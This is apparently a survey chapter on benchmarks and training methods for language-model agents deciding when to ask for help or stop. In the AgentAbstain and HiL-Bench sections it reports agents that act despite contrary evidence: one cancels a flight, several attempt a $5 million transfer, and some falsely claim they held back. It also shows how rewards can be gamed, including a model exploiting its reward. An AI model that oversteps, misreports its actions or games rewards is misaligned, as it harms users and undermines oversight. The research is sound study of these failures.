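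Yan and Zhang's algorithm keeps a list of the rules that the learner could still identify and asks about the item that divides this list most evenly. Its worst-case cost is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. If the labeler breaks the agreement and leaves no rule identifiable, the algorithm can detect this and stop. However, the learner relies on the agreement to interpret refusals, so if a labeler declines because she doesn't know the answer, the learner may rule out the correct rule.

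### Oracles that change

Most of the methods described so far assume that the oracle's answer probabilities for a given question stay the same over time. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, drops this assumption for oracles that can pursue goals, use tools or act on files and databases. Such an oracle has a hidden state h. Its response to a query q depends on q, h and the state of the environment, and each query can change h. The answer probabilities for the same question can therefore change over time, and the agent can't see why.

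An agent can become overconfident if it wrongly treats repeated answers as independent. Suppose the robot starts 70% sure that a leaflet is rubbish. It asks its flatmate, who is right 80% of the time, three times and hears "rubbish" each time. If it treats the answers as independent, it becomes 99.3% sure. But if she just repeats her first answer, the second and third add no information, and the robot should be only about 90% sure. An answer from the owner would then be worth 0.19 points, but the robot would value it at 0.013. At a query cost of 0.1, it would wrongly decide not to ask the owner.

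A changing oracle can also make the price of a question hard to predict. Wang separates the cost of the text the agent sends and receives from the cost of the oracle's internal work, which the agent doesn't see. Two questions of the same length may differ greatly in price if one requires a quick lookup and the other a long search.

An oracle that can act may also do irreversible damage while answering. Wang calls an action a goal loss if it makes an achievable goal unachievable, for example by deleting the only copy of a file the task requires. Asking again can correct a wrong answer, but it may not undo such an action. If a task needs ten steps and each carries an unavoidable 2% risk of goal loss, the agent can succeed at most 82% of the time, however many questions it asks.

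## Language-model agents that decide when to ask

Many agents that now have to decide when to ask are language models. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and the model works through it step by step, opening files, running commands and reading the results. All of this text forms the model's context, which it reads before each step. When the model asks a question, the answer becomes part of the context and can influence every later step. The context therefore holds what the agent has learned, much as a recurrent network's memory does, but it contains no explicit probabilities from which the agent could calculate the value of an answer.

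The oracle may be the user, an expert or a stronger model. Asking a person takes their attention and delays the agent, so an agent that stops at midnight to ask about a date format may wait until morning. Using a stronger model usually costs money for each token, a word or part of a word.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, point out that Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions and that Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. They argue that these agents rarely ask at the right time. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this, because their instructions are complete and an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that checks.

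### Tasks with missing facts

HiL-Bench contains 300 tasks. In half of them the agent repairs software, and in the other half it turns a question in English into a database query. Annotators hid three to five facts in each task, which produced 1,131 gaps in total. Of these gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are pairs of contradictory statements. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Another mentions countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently.

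Reviewers rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their screening models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with all the facts. An agent that never asks therefore fails almost every task.

An agent can't ask everything at the start, because many gaps become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

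The agent asks its questions through a tool. Behind the tool, another language model compares each question with a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the missing fact. Otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions with

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the agent's questions that targeted a gap and recall is the share of gaps it resolved. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would score 80%.

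The score penalises every wasted question equally, whether it interrupts a surgeon or nobody, and does not penalise useful questions.

### Guesses and unused doubts

The table gives results for four models. A model solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
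| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
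| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The large drop can occur even when models find many of the gaps, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If an agent finds each of four gaps with a probability of 61%, independently of the others, it finds all four on only 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to the 39% that Opus achieved on the database tasks.

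The two GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although the average task had nearly four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to target a gap.

Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures by type. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. For example, when GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Opus was more likely to notice a problem and then do nothing about it. In 9 of 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. It had nobody to ask in those runs, but the figure was still 8 of 20 in runs where it could ask someone.

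Access to the simulated user changed Gemini's errors more than it removed them. Without access, Gemini never ran the decisive command in 28 of its 50 tool-use failures on the database tasks. With access, this happened in only 3 of 17 failures, but in the other 14 it ran a wrong command. Trinh and colleagues describe these patterns as stable characteristics of each model family, a strong conclusion to draw from such small samples.

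In the paper's later leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and resolved 55% of the gaps in them. Opus 4.7 solved 15% of the software tasks. On the database tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 27%, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each solved 39%.

### The simulated user

The simulated user in HiL-Bench always knows the answer, replies immediately and never gets tired of questions. A real user may be away, misunderstand the question or not know what counts as a quick pit stop until she sees some results. She may also become less attentive as the agent asks more questions, like the users of the exercise app. The simulated user's answers come from a fixed list, so the agent can't get a more convenient answer by asking a leading question.

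In other respects the simulated user is less helpful than a person. It rejects questions that are too broad and never fills more than one gap per question, whereas a colleague might answer a broad question by explaining the purpose of the task and fill two gaps at once. The simulated user also wrongly rejected about one valid question in eleven in a check against human judgements. An agent trained with this user may learn to send five narrow questions one at a time, when a real user would rather answer a single message.

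### Rewarding good questions

To see whether training helps, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning. An Ask-F1 score at the end of a task gives little information about which questions were good, so they rewarded each question separately. The model gained 0.3 points for a question that targeted an unresolved gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it also received a reward between 0 and 1, equal to the share of gaps it had resolved. Because good questions are rewarded immediately, the model can learn to ask them before it learns to use the answers. The obstacle for Norman and Clune's networks was that asking didn't become worthwhile until they had learned to use the answers.

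Trinh and colleagues trained one model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 further tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the number of solved tasks all improved. Each model also improved on the kind of task it had not been trained on. They conclude that the models learned a general ability to detect uncertainty they can't resolve by themselves.

A model could improve on both sets simply by learning always to ask several narrow questions, because every task has three to five gaps and the same simulated user. Tasks with nothing missing would distinguish this habit from real judgement, since a model with judgement would ask nothing. The test sets are also small, so each task counts for 3.3 percentage points.

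The reward leaves room for gaming as well. In a task with four gaps, resolving one earns 0.3 points immediately and another 0.25 at the end. A question with a probability p of hitting an unresolved gap therefore raises the expected reward if

0.55 · p > 0.1 · (1 − p)

which is true for any p above about 15%. A model that maximised this reward would keep asking even if more than four in five of its questions missed. Solving the task earns nothing extra. A model that resolved all four gaps without a wasted question would collect 2.2 points even if it then stopped working. The trained models did solve more tasks, so they had not learned to do this, but longer training on the same reward might teach them to.

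Ask-F1 has its own loophole, because its formula counts a question as useful if it targets any gap, even one the agent has already resolved. Suppose a task has four gaps and an agent asks four questions, two of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision and recall are both 50%, so it scores 50%. If it then repeats one of the useful questions six times, its precision rises to 80% and its score to 62%, although it has learned nothing new. The training reward closes this loophole by penalising repeats.

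### When the right move is to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has an ordinary version, which the agent should complete, and an altered version in which one change makes going ahead wrong. An agent passes a pair if it completes the ordinary version and either refuses or asks for clarification in the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

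In one case, the agent has to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they mentioned the contradiction, which in a real booking system would have left the traveller without a flight.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini completed more of the ordinary tasks (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Opus), but Opus stopped correctly in more of the altered ones (79.0%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini). On average, the models completed 80.6% of the ordinary tasks and stopped correctly in 59.1% of the altered ones. They did best when a tool was missing, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when evidence conflicted, passing 28%.

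In some altered tasks, the agent could discover the problem only while working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had read the evidence but continued anyway. Having the relevant information in context therefore does not ensure that an agent will act on it.

An agent that weighed the value of an answer would also stop more readily when a mistake could do more damage. Liu and colleagues compared tasks that change something, such as deleting a file, with tasks that only call for a report. The agents' final messages were refusals in 63.0% of the tasks that change something and 62.0% of the reporting tasks. This suggests that the models respond to signs that something is wrong, but that their response depends little on the consequences of going ahead.

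Some failures are much worse than others. In 17.8% of runs on altered tasks, the agent did no harm but never told the user that it had stopped or why. In 19.7% it went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In 2.6% it claimed to have held back, though in most of these runs it had already taken the action. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should not have, and failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

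AgentAbstain ends each task when the agent asks for clarification, so it doesn't test whether the agent would use the reply well. Language models generated all the environments, though human annotators rated at least 94% of a sample of the pairs as well designed.

### Paying a larger model for advice

When the oracle is another model, experimenters can measure its price exactly. In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) let a model with 7 billion parameters consult one with 35 billion at most once on each mathematics or programming problem. The larger model sees only the question, not the smaller model's work so far. Kim and colleagues charge 1 unit for each token of the question and 6 for each token of the answer, so a 100-token question with a 500-token answer costs 3,100 units.

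Before training, small models often asked less on harder problems, and many of their questions left out facts that the adviser needed. When they asked, they often did worse than they would have alone.

The obvious remedy is to reward a question if it helps, but whether asking helps depends on how well the model writes its questions, which it hasn't yet learned. Kim and colleagues avoid this circularity by training in three stages:

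- The small model first learns whether to ask. It attempts each problem 16 times without help, and if it succeeds 12 times or fewer, the problem counts as one it should ask about. The model then earns 1 point whenever its decision to ask or not matches this label.
- A second copy of the small model learns to write the questions. It earns a reward only if the question makes sense by itself, the answer fits within a token budget, and the small model goes on to solve the problem.
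- The small model then learns to use the advice. Up to the moment it asks, its reward combines the label from the first stage with a small bonus for a correct solution. After that, only the solution counts.

The correlation between a problem's difficulty and how often the model asked rose from −0.32 before training to 0.75 after the first stage. It was 0.72 with a stricter label, under which the model was to ask only if it had solved a problem at most 4 times in 16. The model trained with the looser label asked on 20% of the problems in a standard mathematics set and 85% of those from AIME, a difficult competition. It also tended to ask earlier on harder mathematics problems, although its training did not reward good timing.

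The token budgets ranged from 512 to 16,384. With a low budget, the small model tended to ask about a particular subproblem, but with a higher one it more often passed the original problem to the adviser. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, the method sometimes beat a hypothetical router that was told in advance which model did better on each problem. The router has to give the whole problem to one model, whereas here the small model can do most of the work and ask the adviser only for the part it lacks.

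The label measures how much help the small model needs, not how much the help would improve its answer. Suppose the model solves one problem 50% of the time alone and 90% of the time with advice, but never solves a second problem, even with advice. Asking raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points on the first problem and by nothing on the second, but both carry the label "ask". The third stage doesn't correct this, because asking about the second problem still earns the point for matching the label.

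The reward doesn't include a penalty for asking, either. That penalty comes from the choice of label and the token budget. Kim and colleagues trained a separate question writer for each budget, so the change in the questions shows what training produces under different limits, not how one agent responds when the penalty changes.

### A limit on errors

A user may prefer to set an acceptable error rate and pay as little as possible to stay within it. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, train a policy called CCPO to do this. In each of up to four rounds, a small model reasons about a question and answers it. GPT-4o then judges whether the answer is right and supplies a short correction if it isn't. The policy can accept the small model's answer, accept GPT-4o's or go to another round. It always consults GPT-4o at least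 once, so it decides whether to ask again.

The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of answers instead of one and adjusts the size of the set so that it contains the right answer often enough. The policy assigns a probability to each of its three options and follows every option whose probability is above a threshold. Training changes the policy to reduce the total cost, subject to

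P(the set contains the right answer, or no available option leads to it) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the user's limit on errors. Si and colleagues make a final adjustment to the threshold using 200 questions that the policy has not trained on.

The table shows results for α = 0.1, with costs in US cents for 200 questions. HotpotQA requires the agent to combine facts from several sources, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Coverage is how often the condition inside the brackets was true.

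| Test | Method | Cost | Coverage | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | CCPO | 6.6 | 90.2% | 2.35 |
| HotpotQA | Fixed uncertainty thresholds | 9.2 | 92.3% | 2.00 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o chooses each step | 18.7 | 78.0% | 1.00 |
| MMLU | CCPO | 7.9 | 92.0% | 2.14 |
| MMLU | Fixed uncertainty thresholds | 17.0 | 92.0% | 2.00 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o chooses each step | 25.4 | 93.0% | 1.00 |

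CCPO was the cheapest of these methods on both tests, but it returns about two answers, and someone must choose between them. On MMLU, letting GPT-4o choose each step cost three times as much as CCPO but reached slightly higher coverage with a single answer.

The guarantee also does not count misses on questions that neither model can answer. If 20 of 100 questions were of this kind, the set could lack the right answer for all 20 and for 10 of the others, and the policy would still meet a 90% target. The target therefore measures how well the policy uses the two models, not how often the set contains the right answer.

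### An expert the agent has never met

Kim and colleagues' model and CCPO both trained with the oracle they later consulted. An agent deployed in a new workplace has not trained with the oracle there. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, using game-playing and robotic agents. The agent, which they call the novice, has mastered its training tasks without needing help. It then faces unfamiliar tasks alongside an expert, and a learned rule determines which of them acts at each step.

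Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments: three grid puzzles, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. When the expert acts, the step earns

R − α · R̄

where R is the ordinary reward, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is a price between 0 and 1. If the expert normally earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1, and with α = 0.5 each step by the expert costs 0.05 points. At α = 1, an agent that always hands over control earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues test each rule at several prices and combine the results into one score.

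The designers have to choose a rule for when to ask before the agent has encountered the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues solve this by simulating the situation on the training tasks. The fully trained novice stands in for the expert, and a weaker version, trained on only a few tasks, stands in for the novice. They compare candidate rules in this simulation and use the best one in the real test.

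They compared 23 methods. Some ask for help when the novice's action probabilities show little confidence. Others ask when the input looks unlike anything in training, which is a cruder version of the distance check that protects agents with a mentor. The simplest hand over control at random. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random handovers beat more elaborate methods in several. Rules based on confidence did significantly better than rules based on unfamiliarity in 10 environments.

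To estimate the best possible performance, Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a rule on the test tasks themselves, with the real expert present. The ordinary methods often performed much worse than this rule, especially in the video games and robot tasks. Choosing perfectly among the candidates would have helped little in most environments, but adding better candidates, taken from the reinforcement-learning rule, substantially improved performance in 10 of the 19. The rehearsal was therefore good enough in most cases, and the main weakness was that a single threshold on confidence or unfamiliarity is too simple a rule.

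The reinforcement-learning rule usually did better when given direct observations of the environment than when given only the novice's internal calculations. Danesh and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop useful signals of its own uncertainty. They left out environments where they could not make the weaker copy perform enough like the novice on its new tasks, so the rehearsal may be less reliable in general than their results suggest.

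### Estimating what is left to spend

When questions are limited, each one is worth more if more work lies ahead, so an agent that underestimates the remaining work will tend to use up its questions too soon.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make such estimates. They recorded agents working without a limit, then showed each model its own record up to a certain point. The model had to give a range for the tokens or other resources it would still need, or declare the task impossible within the budget. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching for facts, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

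All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, in every type of task. The best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the warehouse task, where its estimated range contained the true cost only 50.2% of the time. Models with high success rates did not always make good estimates. In failing runs, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

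The late warnings are still useful. If an agent had stopped as soon as it declared a task impossible, it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because agents sometimes completed a task after declaring it impossible. An agent could ask for help at that point instead of giving up, although Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

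On the box-pushing puzzle, training a smaller model on correct examples raised its accuracy in judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Its cost ranges were harder to improve, containing the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely. The model either declared every task impossible or exploited the reward by giving answers in an invalid format. Evidently, a reward for admitting difficulty can fail in the same way as a reward for asking.

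### The fewest questions possible

These experiments compare agents with one another or with a trained rule, which may not be the best possible. If a problem is small enough, one can calculate exactly how many questions a perfect agent would need. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) does this for a version of Twenty Questions. A table lists every possible target and its answer to every permitted question. Each target is equally likely to be the correct one, and each answer eliminates the targets that don't fit.

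Let C be the set of remaining targets and T(C) the smallest expected number of further questions. If one target remains, T is zero. Otherwise

T(C) = 1 + min_j [ (|C_yes| / |C|) · T(C_yes) + (|C_no| / |C|) · T(C_no) ]

where j runs over the questions that can still divide C, and C_yes and C_no are the targets left after each answer. Starting with the smallest sets and working upward gives the best question in every situation. Dutta and colleagues call the average number of extra questions that a model asks its planning gap.

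An invented example with eight targets shows why the agent has to look ahead:

| Question | Targets for which the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 4, 5 |
| D | 1, 6 |
| E | 2, 7 |

Question A gives the most information because it divides the targets evenly. But either answer leaves four targets, and no remaining question divides those four in half, so an agent that starts with A needs 3.25 questions on average. Question B gives slightly less information but leaves groups that are easier to divide, so an agent that starts with B needs 3.125 on average. An agent that always picks the most informative next question therefore has a planning gap of 0.125 here.

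Dutta and colleagues' agent decides whether to ask at all by comparing the price of a question with its value of information, measured in losses avoided. They also derive a simpler rule that uses the amount of information gained instead, but the two rules agree only for a particular way of measuring loss. With other losses, an agent following the simpler rule can pay for facts that don't change its decision, as the robot did when it asked about the new spray.

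The exact calculation needs a complete list of targets and answers. HiL-Bench has no such list, because its reviewers chose gaps whose answers an agent could not find by trying the possibilities. The benchmark can show that an agent recognises a gap, but not that it weighs the value of an answer against the penalty for asking, because every gap is decisive and only useless questions lower the score. A test for this would keep the missing fact the same and vary the penalty for asking or the harm from a wrong guess. An agent that weighs answers would ask about a date format before deleting old records, but might guess when labelling a draft chart.
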